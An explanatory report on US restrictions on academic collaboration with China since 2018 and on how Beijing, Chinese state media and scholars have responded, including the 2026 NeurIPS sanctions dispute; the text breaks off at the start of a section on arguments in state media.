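# How China's government and scholars have responded to US restrictions on academic collaboration

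## What has the United States restricted, and who answers for China?

Since 2018 the US government has restricted how American and Chinese scientists can work together. Prosecutors have charged academics who did not disclose ties to China, consular officers have refused visas to some Chinese graduate students, and federal agencies that fund university research have begun to exclude partners at a growing number of Chinese institutions. The US government says the Chinese state uses open research, and the people who travel to do it, to obtain technology for its armed forces and industry. The Chinese government rejects this and calls the measures discriminatory. Some restrictions have applied for years, but two of the most sweeping were still proposals in early December 2026.

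### Prosecutions and visas

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. It won some espionage cases. In 2021, for example, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation technology. But prosecutors also charged university researchers, mostly with hiding from American funding agencies that they held Chinese posts or grants, rather than with passing on secrets. They won convictions against a few, including the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber.

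Three of the best-known prosecutions of scientists of Chinese origin failed. In September 2021, after a jury failed to agree on a verdict, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer accused of concealing a post in Beijing from NASA. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because they concluded they could not prove them at trial. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2022, but the trial judge threw out three of the four convictions and an appeals court reversed the last in July 2024.

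According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, critics said the China Initiative had ended up punishing academics of Chinese descent for faulty disclosure forms instead of countering real threats. The Justice Department closed the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then ran the department's national security division, said he had seen no sign of bias in prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under China's name had fed a perception that the department treated people with Chinese ties differently. Investigations of Chinese espionage continued under a strategy that also covers other countries.

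President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing civilian science into military use. Undergraduates are exempt. Trump argued that Beijing uses some of its postgraduate students and researchers abroad to collect intellectual property. The State Department has not published a list of these institutions, so an applicant may find out only at the consulate that a former university is covered. The department revoked more than 1,000 visas under the order in the first three months. The Biden administration kept the order, and Trump has not withdrawn it.

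On 28 May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made a much broader threat, saying that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in critical fields. He defined neither group, and the party has about 100 million members. But within two weeks, after trade talks in London, Trump said he had no objection to Chinese students at American universities, and in August 2025 he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then enrolled. The government has continued to revoke foreign students' visas, but there is little sign that it has revoked Chinese students' visas on the scale Rubio implied.

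The visa change of July 2026 applies to foreign students of every nationality. Until then the government admitted students for "duration of status", meaning for as long as their approved course lasted, with no expiry date on the entry record. A final rule that the Department of Homeland Security announced on 16 July replaces this with fixed periods. The department's draft of August 2025 set a limit of four years, after which students would have to apply for an extension. Officials called the old system a loophole that let people stay indefinitely without routine oversight, and said that fixed terms would combat fraud and strengthen national security, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*. Legal experts warned of damage to the economy and to innovation. A four-year limit would affect doctoral students most, since an American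 doctorate in science commonly takes five years or more, and many of those students are Chinese.

### Research money

Grant conditions apply to American professors, so they can affect Chinese scientists who never apply for a visa. Of the three funding measures that drew Chinese protests or commentary in 2026, only the Defense Department's is fully in force.

Congress required the Section 1286 list in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. The list covers foreign institutions that the Defense Department, now the Department of War, finds to be engaged in "problematic activities". The department says the list is meant to counter unauthorised technology transfer. The update of 23 July 2026 lists 130 academic and research institutions, including 88 in mainland China and others in Russia and Iran. More than 25 are new, according to the University of Illinois.

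*Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reported that the update extended the restrictions beyond military-linked institutions, since two of the additions, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are among China's most prestigious civilian universities. The department's stated test, however, is conduct, not military ownership. It says it has confirmed activities at each listed institution that make the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*. Objecting that Fudan is a civilian university therefore does not fully answer the American charge, but the charge is broad, because an activity can make misappropriation more likely even if nobody has stolen anything.

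From fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the department may not fund fundamental research (work whose results scientists normally publish openly) that involves collaboration with a listed institution, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. The department has also warned American universities that such collaborations could count against them when they seek future funding. On 17 August 2026 it sent 30 of them formal notices requiring immediate reviews of their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and with renamed Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that China sponsors abroad, ClearanceJobs reported. By October some had cut those ties, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

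The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of basic research, plans to go further. On 8 July 2026 it gave notice of a planned policy in a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. No NSF money could support research in collaboration with an institution on a US restricted-party list, or with that institution's employees. While a grant ran, its lead scientists could not hold a post at such an institution or accept research support from one. Applicants would have to certify that they met these conditions when they submitted a proposal. NSF had previously tried to balance the risks and benefits of such work. It now argues that managing the risk within a project is not sufficient, because the government has already decided that these institutions warrant restrictions on security or foreign-policy grounds.

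The policy draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Together they cover hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories. *Science* magazine, excerpted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, reported that the policy would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) refers more cautiously to "many Chinese scientists" and gives Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China as examples.

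It is less clear what counts as collaborating, because the letter doesn't define it. The law firm Steptoe, in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, advises universities to examine joint publications, visiting scholars and data sharing. The outcome of Hu's trial had depended partly on a similar uncertainty about how NASA's restriction on work with China applied to university staff.

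The NSF ban is not yet formally in force. Inside Higher Ed had expected it to start on 1 October 2026, but NSF tied the start to new grant guidance, which it has not finished. NSF published a second draft of the guidance on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. The draft keeps the ban and protects attendance at international conferences where scientists exchange information openly. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biological societies, welcomed that protection. On 4 December, McKenzie's *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026) still described the restrictions as proposed, and reported warnings from research organisations that the restrictions could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. However, NSF already applies the restrictions in certain reviews of proposals and awards, according to the University of South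 Alabama's *Research Security*.

The third measure would apply to every federal agency. On 29 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed new rules for all federal grants. Much of the text concerns domestic disputes, such as how far political appointees should control grant decisions. According to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), one provision would extend the existing restrictions on bilateral work with China to all federal assistance programmes and to more countries and institutions.

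OMB's model is the Wolf Amendment of 2011, which bars NASA from funding bilateral work with the Chinese government or any Chinese-owned entity. R&D World reported that NASA has recently told some grantees they may be in breach and could be sued for fraudulent use of government money. OMB's justification is that the amendment restricts funding for work with foreign adversaries but covers only certain agencies.

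The Wolf Amendment allows multilateral projects in which China is one of several partners, but OMB's new rule would block those too, as the American Institute of Physics pointed out. A large international physics or climate project with a Chinese member could therefore be blocked under the new rule but not under the Wolf Amendment.

OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026. Congress blocked it temporarily with a clause in a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). The law, which Trump signed on 2 September, forbids OMB to issue or finalise the rule, or one substantially like it, through 11 December. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from a biologists' organisation that wants the rule withdrawn,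 warns that nothing would prevent OMB from going ahead after that date unless Congress renews the block. NSF had begun to write parts of OMB's proposal into its own guidance but has removed them. It has kept its separate ban on restricted institutions.

### Who speaks for China

The Chinese government responds through several offices. Foreign ministry spokespeople state the official position on visas, arrests and relations with Washington at regular press briefings. They speak with the government's authority, but their ministry does not run universities or trade policy. The commerce ministry administers export controls and can penalise foreign companies, so it has the means to act on its threats. It protested against the July update of the Section 1286 list and promised "necessary measures", without saying what they would be, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation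 curbs* (2026).

State media publish these statements with commentary, but the outlets differ in standing. Xinhua is the state news agency, and official announcements often appear there first. Global Times is a combative tabloid under the party's main newspaper, and its articles are not government policy. Its reporting on American rules can rely heavily on American newspapers. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) took most of its material on the OMB proposal from the Washington Post, including the objections of American universities and scientific bodies. Global Times reported on 12 August that the rule would take effect in December. But the House had not yet voted on the stopgap bill, which only forbids OMB to finish the rule before mid-December and sets no date for it to take effect.

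Two scientific bodies act as intermediaries between the state and individual researchers. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella for scientific societies, works under Communist Party leadership and describes itself as a bridge between the party and the country's scientists and engineers. It cannot make law, but the money and awards it gives member societies and young researchers lend its positions practical weight. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a CAST member, represents computer scientists. It sorts the world's computing conferences and journals into three classes, and many Chinese universities use this ranking when they award degrees, hire or promote. A CCF decision about NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference run by a California foundation, or another foreign conference can therefore change where Chinese researchers send their papers.

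Individual academics speak for themselves in principle, but readers abroad mostly encounter them through state media, whose editors choose whom to quote. China Daily followed the commerce ministry's July statement with comments from two experts who agreed with it. One of them, Zhou Mi, works at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, which belongs to the ministry, so his support adds little independent evidence. The other, Xiamen University economist Cai Qingfeng, called for both countries to reject zero-sum thinking, which was more about relations between them than about research.

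Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics and AI centre in Shenzhen and used to do research in the United States, told Global Times that the NSF policy builds a "talent wall" and could weaken America's ability to attract leading scientists. This warning fits the official line, but it can also be checked against where scientists go. It is harder to know what scholars who stay silent think. Chinese universities answer to party committees, and a professor who thought Washington's concerns about military research had some merit would have little to gain by telling a state newspaper so.

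## What have Beijing and its state media said and done?

Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to American restrictions on research since 2020, using largely the same arguments. They say that Washington uses national security as a pretext, discriminates against Chinese people and institutions, contradicts its own talk of openness and harms American science. Many American scientists agree about the harm to science. The claim that security is a pretext is weaker, because some of the security cases are real and Beijing now restricts the movement of its own AI specialists on similar grounds. China's ministries have answered the research restrictions mainly with protests and warnings, but have retaliated much more readily over trade.

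### The official statements

On 30 October 2020, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin responded to a Johns Hopkins University report on the China Initiative. The report said that the FBI had encouraged all 94 US attorney districts, the regional divisions for federal prosecution, to investigate cases related to China. According to China Daily's *US urged to stop suppression of Chinese academics* (2020), Wang called the programme a resurgence of McCarthyism, the 1950s hunt for supposed communists in American public life. He argued that it was no wonder officials had brought so many charges if they were now required to find Chinese wrongdoing.

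On 14 September 2021, another spokesman, Zhao Lijian, responded to an open letter against the China Initiative that 177 Stanford University faculty members had sent to the Justice Department the day before. They wrote that the programme had strayed from its mission, was harming American competitiveness in research and was fuelling biases that raised concerns about racial profiling. Zhao presented the letter as proof that more Americans now saw the programme as a tool to contain and suppress China, as CGTN reported in *'China Initiative' program is a tool to contain, suppress China*. However, the faculty members' criticism implied that the programme had originally had a real security mission, whereas Zhao's point was that this mission had been a cover all along.

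Zhao also said that none of the example cases on the Justice Department's website at the end of March 2021 involved the theft of intellectual property or commercial secrets. That was wrong about the programme as a whole, because prosecutors had charged Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer, in 2018, but it was closer to the truth about academics.

After the Justice Department closed the China Initiative in 2022, the main dispute was over visas and universities. On 23 May 2025, reporters asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the Trump administration's attempt to stop Harvard enrolling international students. She said China opposed politicising educational cooperation. A second reporter asked about US lawmakers' allegation that Harvard had hosted and trained members of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a Chinese state organisation under US sanctions. According to the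 transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 23, 2025* (2025), Mao called the sanctions illicit and demanded that Washington lift them, but did not say whether the training had happened.

Six days later Mao responded to Rubio's threat to revoke Chinese students' visas. She called it "politically motivated and discriminatory" and said it exposed American hypocrisy over freedom and openness. A Bloomberg reporter had asked whether to expect retaliation, but the only action Mao mentions in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 29, 2025* (2025), is a protest to the US government. *China condemns US plans to revoke Chinese student visas* (Zhao, 2025) gives the traditional diplomatic wording, "solemn representations", a formal complaint from one government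 to another.

Beijing formally complained again in October 2025, this time about Congress. The House of Representatives' select committee on China had published an investigation and proposed limits on educational exchange. On 9 October Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused the committee of spreading disinformation and urged the United States to honour Trump's commitment to welcoming Chinese students, according to CGTN's *China slams U.S. House committee for attacking China and blocking education exchange*. Trump's reversal on student visas had allowed Beijing to cite the president's position against Congress.

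The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) took the lead in 2026, when the Pentagon expanded the Section 1286 list. On 29 July, six days after the update, it accused Washington of "politicizing, weaponizing, and instrumentalizing" scientific cooperation. It called the American allegations groundless but did not discuss the conduct of any listed institution. The ministry issued a second statement on 23 October, just after the Pentagon announced that the universities it had ordered to review their ties had "fully mitigated" the relationships they identified with listed institutions. A ministry spokesperson said that Washington was coercing its own research institutions into "taking sides" and that this would backfire, as Xinhua reported in *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026).

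Wang and Zhao defended individual researchers and asked whether American courts would treat them fairly. The commerce ministry defends institutions, in much the same words about "overstretching" national security that it uses when Washington sanctions Chinese companies.

### How state media use American critics

State media cite more evidence than the ministries do, and much of it is American. In April 2026 the House committee opened an online channel for scholars to report research with organisations linked to China's defence industry. It cited papers that academics at the University of Washington and Texas A&M University had written with colleagues at Chinese institutions on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. Mao Ning said the committee's efforts to contain China were almost "hysterical". Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Whistleblower' Scheme Hurts Tech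 Ties with China* (2026) defended her by arguing that US export controls exempt fundamental research meant for open publication, so scientists may write such papers with colleagues at listed institutions.

The exemption does not settle the dispute, because a scientist may be free to publish with a Chinese colleague and still have no right to federal money for the work. The Pentagon had banned funding for research with institutions on its own list seven months before the article appeared. The newspaper's worry about anonymous or careless accusations is harder to dismiss. The committee was inviting academics to report one another and, according to the newspaper, had set out no clear safeguards for checking their reports.

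As evidence of past damage, the newspaper cited work from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics institute, which found that government investigations of collaboration with China had reduced scientific output in the fields affected. It also cited the American magazine MIT Technology Review, which found that only about a quarter of China Initiative defendants had been convicted by the end of 2021. Many of the other cases were still open, often because the defendant was outside the United States.

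In *US' academic McCarthyism self-harming*, a China Daily column on the Pentagon's October announcement, Li (2026) makes a more careful case than the ministries do. He concedes that protecting sensitive military technology is "a legitimate responsibility of any government", but objects that Washington treats affiliation with an institution as evidence of wrongdoing instead of examining individual projects. He adds that American universities complied because they feared losing money, not necessarily because they agreed.

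Li is less careful with the facts. He writes that 30 universities had "fully terminated" their research partnerships with listed institutions, but according to Xinhua, the Pentagon said they had "mitigated" the relationships they identified. He also calls the chilling effect "already measurable", citing a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States in which 72 per cent felt unsafe and 61 per cent had considered leaving. The survey dates from the winter of 2021–22, as the China Initiative was ending, so although it is good evidence of fear at that time, it cannot measure the effect of a Pentagon order in 2026.

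American universities' position also supports Beijing less than these articles suggest. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the Pentagon's August order implied wrongdoing without evidence. But *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that she also said her council had helped develop the first version of the list, and that most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She objected to how the government was enforcing the policy, but did not call national security a pretext.

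### How well Beijing's arguments hold up

Several kinds of evidence support the American case that the threat is real. The Xu conviction shows that a Chinese intelligence officer tried to steal technology. A jury found that Lieber had lied to federal investigators about his role in a Chinese recruitment programme and had not declared income from a university in Wuhan. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets, but an agency that funds a scientist has reason to want to know who else is paying him. Some listed institutions also have clear military ties, such as the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which belongs to China's armed forces.

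In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes a broader claim, that the Chinese state treats academic exchange itself as a way to acquire technology. The committee says China's military-civil fusion strategy explicitly calls for using global academic exchanges to strengthen its military and industry. It traces this approach to a 1950 agreement under which China sent tens of thousands of students and technicians to the Soviet Union. That agreement is weak evidence for the claim, because the Soviet Union was an ally and had agreed to train them.

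*Fox in the Henhouse*, another report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, examines research funded by the Pentagon. It quotes a description of a technology for lightweight structures, which the US Navy and Boeing had used, as having great significance for China's "modern defense construction". It also criticises the Pentagon for uneven checks on this research. Together these findings support closer scrutiny of particular projects, but they do not establish that all 88 Chinese institutions on the list pose a comparable risk, which is where Li's objection is strongest.

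Whether the measures are discriminatory depends on the measure. The Section 1286 list includes Russian and Iranian institutions, and the new fixed terms for student visas apply to every nationality. But Proclamation 10043 applies only to Chinese citizens, and Rubio's threat was aimed at Chinese students. Governments often treat foreign nationals differently according to their country, and Washington justifies doing so here by citing Chinese state policy. An accusation of bias against people of Chinese descent, including American citizens, would be more serious. The Stanford professors feared such bias, and the failed prosecutions gave them reason to, though Olsen said he had seen no sign of it.

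Of Beijing's claims, the one with the most American support is that the restrictions damage American science, though Chinese officials and newspapers sometimes overstate it. Tang (2026), in *Research Cooperation Threatens National Security?*, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, says that curbing cooperation will speed up the decline of America's technological lead, but offers no evidence. The commerce ministry said in October that decoupling would harm both sides, and the experts whom Times Higher Education consulted in August thought both countries were losing. If both are losing, the Pentagon could accept some damage to American research in order to slow China's. Joseph Jewell, an assistant secretary at the Pentagon, describes the audits as protecting research investments from "foreign exploitation", according to The Jerusalem Post. Neither government has shown how large the losses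 are compared with the security gained.

Mao's charge of hypocrisy has some merit, because the United States presents itself as a defender of open science. American critics answer that China does not offer the openness it demands. The House Select Committee on the CCP points to joint institutes that American universities run with Chinese partners in China. It says that these institutes operate under Chinese law, with Chinese-majority boards and party members in their leadership, and that the American partners accept limits on academic freedom. The committee is hostile to Beijing, but the Chinese government has also tightened its own controls since 2025.

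### China's own limits on exchange

In early 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, but did not ban them from going. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

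By May 2026 government agencies had begun to require official approval for foreign trips by certain founders, researchers and executives in AI, including at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as for their rank or employer. Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, but the extension to private AI firms was new. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

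These reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the approval system covers. The State Council, China's cabinet, has published a separate rule that took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, authorities may bar citizens from leaving if they break rules, such as those on technology exports, in ways that may endanger "industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Under Article 6, officials must normally give the person written reasons, but need not notify them if doing so could affect national security. Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), described safety alerts for tourists in some detail, but on restrictions said only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

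The written rule is narrower than some headlines implied. Song and Guan, lawyers who analysed it for technology companies, say the authorities can use it to stop people leaving only if there has been a violation, not merely because of their job or employer. So the rule does not explain the approvals Bloomberg described, which apply to people nobody has accused of anything. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thinks officials could still stretch the rule's vague terms, and that outsiders will learn how far only from actual cases.

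Other rules cover technical help and data. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, investment regulations in force since 1 July 2026 restrict sending technical staff abroad, or giving guidance and training across borders, where these involve prohibited exports. Since 2019, foreign organisations have needed a Chinese partner, and usually official approval, to study Chinese human genetic material. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data bearing on national security and interests, a phrase the law does not define. That spring CNKI, the country's main database of academic papers, suspended overseas access to some collections, including dissertations.

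China's controls do not make the American ones wise or fair. Its limits on AI travel reportedly fall mostly on people in companies, whereas the American funding bans reach open research at ordinary universities. But Chinese officials, like American ones, fear that experts will carry valuable knowledge to a rival, and they restrict some people who have done nothing wrong. That makes it difficult for Beijing to argue that American fears are only a pretext.

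### Protests, warnings and retaliation

Besides protesting formally, Beijing has warned its own students. In June 2019 the education ministry told them that American visa refusals and delays were increasing. In April 2025, after Ohio passed a law restricting academic ties with China, it advised them to assess the risks before studying in certain states. Such warnings can reduce the number of Chinese students paying American fees, though students can still decide for themselves.

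The ministries have also promised to act without saying what they would do. The commerce ministry spoke of "necessary measures" in July 2026 and used nearly the same phrase in October. It does not appear to have announced any countermeasure tied to the Section 1286 list by early December.

Beijing's threat on 17 July 2026 to retaliate against new US visa rules concerned journalists, though it came closer than its other threats to covering students. Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, reported that day that Beijing had reserved the right to take reciprocal countermeasures against new rules for both groups. But in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), a Bloomberg reporter asked only about journalists' visas. Lin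 Jian first objected generally to American limits on "people-to people exchanges", which could include study, then discussed Chinese media and a 2021 understanding between the two governments on journalists. He made the threat at the end of that passage and never mentioned students.

Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026) and an Associated Press report carried by PBS both agree with the transcript in connecting the threat to the dispute over journalists. Lin also called the American action "country-specific", which fits the Trump administration's proposal to revive a 90-day limit on Chinese reporters' stays better than it fits the student rule, which covers every nationality.

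Beijing does carry out threats in other disputes. In July 2024 it announced visa restrictions on American officials in response to US restrictions on Chinese officials, according to CGTN's *China lodges representations to U.S. over visa curbs on officials* (2024). On 22 June 2026 it placed ten American entities under export controls, which the commerce ministry described as partly a response to Washington's expanded list of "Chinese military companies". On 5 August, a week after first promising to defend the listed universities, the ministry retaliated over American telecommunications rules and forced-labour sanctions. It tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies and added more American entities to a countermeasures list. The ministry called this response "restrained" and did not mention universities.

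One likely reason for the difference is that restricting drone exports hurts American buyers, whereas shutting out American scholars would cut the exchanges Beijing says it wants to keep. Beijing could still shut them out, since the new exit and entry regulation provides for refusing visas to foreigners on its countermeasures lists. CAST and the CCF have come closest to academic retaliation so far, by acting against the NeurIPS conference in a dispute over US sanctions.

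## What do Chinese scholars say the restrictions do to AI research?

Chinese scholars who comment publicly on the US restrictions mostly say that the restrictions are splitting AI research into two camps, and that the split will hurt American scientists while China carries on. Publication figures show that researchers in the two countries are working together less, but not how much of the decline US policy caused. The most serious clash so far, over the NeurIPS conference in March 2026, began when the American organisers barred more Chinese organisations than US law required. Chinese scientific bodies retaliated with penalties that affected Chinese researchers as well as the conference.

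### The NeurIPS dispute

A paper at NeurIPS, an AI conference, can help a young computer scientist win a job or a promotion, in China as elsewhere. The 2025 conference received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), of the mapping project AI World, examined which institutions every accepted paper's authors belonged to. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, they found that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

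On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS released a handbook for that year's conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing an organisation under US sanctions. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The foundation is American, so it must obey US law even when it holds the conference abroad, as it is doing this year in Sydney.

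The NeurIPS handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. The tool covers the SDN list, which identifies people and organizations that Americans generally may not do business with, and other lists with lighter penalties. One of those lists covers Chinese companies that the US government connects with China's military or surveillance industry. Americans may not invest in these companies' shares, but the listing does not bar other dealings, such as reviewing a paper. By linking to the whole database, NeurIPS appeared to exclude companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, and anyone who wrote papers with them, although the law did not require it.

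News reports often blurred these distinctions. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026), published by the business news service Yicai, described the original rule as a ban on the roughly 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, which is closer to the corrected rule. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* named Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among sanctioned institutions. But those two universities are under Commerce Department export controls, which are separate from Treasury sanctions, and Caixin reported that no Chinese university had been publicly added to the SDN list. The handbook therefore mainly threatened companies and the academics who work with them.

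On 25 March, the CCF called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or provide academic services such as reviewing unless the conference changed the rule. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. Losing reviewers would hurt NeurIPS, which needed 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025.

Some researchers independently refused to help with the conference. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, of the Chinese internet company Tencent, turned down senior roles there, according to Caixin. Jiang Nan, who teaches at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers either. She had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country but called the policy absurd and unfair, The Transmitter reported in *Neuroscience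 conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Jiang and Tan work outside China, so obedience to Chinese scientific bodies does not fully explain the anger.

CAST took the strongest action. On 26 March it accused NeurIPS of introducing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. The next day, it announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it was no longer accepting applications for funding to attend the 2026 conference. It would instead spend the money on conferences in China, or on international ones that respect "the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped accepting 2026 NeurIPS papers as "representative achievements", the selected works that show an applicant's record, in applications for projects it funds.

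The organisers apologised on the same day. On the conference website, NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*, they blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said they had never meant to restrict participation beyond their legal obligations. They limited the ban to those on the SDN list and replaced the link. A later version of the handbook, NeurIPS (2026), has only one line about institutional eligibility, which refers authors to US State Department guidelines, although the Treasury keeps the SDN list.

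For most Chinese academics, the corrected rule was the same as in earlier years. But they still depend on a conference whose organisers must follow American sanctions, and the episode showed how quickly a mistake about those sanctions could shut people out. Tan welcomed the correction but said she still disliked living in a world where academic publishing was "subject to unilateral U.S. control". Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, thought the organisers should have said whether they had asked OFAC for exemptions.

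Such a request would have had some precedent. In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers by authors in countries under US embargo. This let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large US publisher, keep reviewing and copy-editing papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba. The 2004 decision concerned whole countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for an organisation on the SDN list. Chinese researchers had a more encouraging precedent from 2019, when the IEEE backed down over a ban affecting Huawei researchers after Chinese academics protested.

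### Did the boycott hold?

CAST kept to its decision after the apology, according to The Wire China, and does not appear to have withdrawn it since. The CCF's position is less clear. It had made its boycott call conditional on the rule, which NeurIPS changed two days later, but it does not seem to have formally ended the call. It also does not seem to have lowered NeurIPS in its conference ranking, which would be its strongest measure. The unofficial directory myhuiban lists NeurIPS 2026 in the CCF's top class, but the entry may be out of date.

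These bodies have leverage because they can make a paper count for less when China assesses its researchers, although neither can forbid a professor to submit abroad. If a paper can't support a grant application, or a university's managers think it looks disloyal, its author is better off submitting the work elsewhere. This also threatens the conference, because Chinese authors supply so many of its papers.

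CAST's formal penalty covers applications for its own projects, not every assessment of a scientist's work, as some reports suggested. CAST also said it would still recognise the influence of NeurIPS papers that China's national scientific societies had fairly evaluated. The Standard reported this exception, but several other outlets left it out.

Informal pressure may have mattered more. A Chinese scientist who used to help oversee reviewing at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that officials or employers would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. Another researcher, at a Chinese university, had not decided whether to submit because his co-authors worked in different regions, institutions and companies, each with its own constraints. Both men spoke anonymously, and two interviews are too few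 to establish how common such decisions were.

Submissions to another conference suggest that Chinese researchers do not always follow official rankings. The CCF had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from class A to class B, yet authors in China sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60 per cent of all submissions. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), concluded that people may overestimate the CCF's influence on where researchers submit. That is plausible, but the downgrade could still have put off some authors, because the review gives no Chinese total for the previous year to compare. Researchers also still earn credit for papers at a class B conference, and nobody had called submitting to IJCAI unpatriotic.

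The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, told authors of their decisions in late September but do not appear to have published a comparable count of submissions or acceptances by country. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the boycott reduced Chinese participation. Attendance in Sydney would not settle the question, because visa refusals can also keep Chinese researchers away. IJCAI, held in Germany in August, had 669 registered participants from China, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer there. An Bo, a senior organiser, said strict visa officers at a consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants.

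Some Chinese scholars are taking part in NeurIPS 2026. Liu Tieyan, founding president of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. He is the first scholar serving at a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk in the conference's main venue, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), a Leiphone article carried by the NetEase (网易) portal. The article presents his invitation as good news and an opportunity for Chinese research institutions, so attending is evidently not taboo for everyone. However, one eminent scientist's invitation is weak evidence of what doctoral students who need the credit will choose to do.

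### The arguments in state media

The best-known Chinese arguments about the wider restrictions come from academics state media chose to quote. These academics were mostly discussing American rules on research funding, which apply to AI and other sciences.

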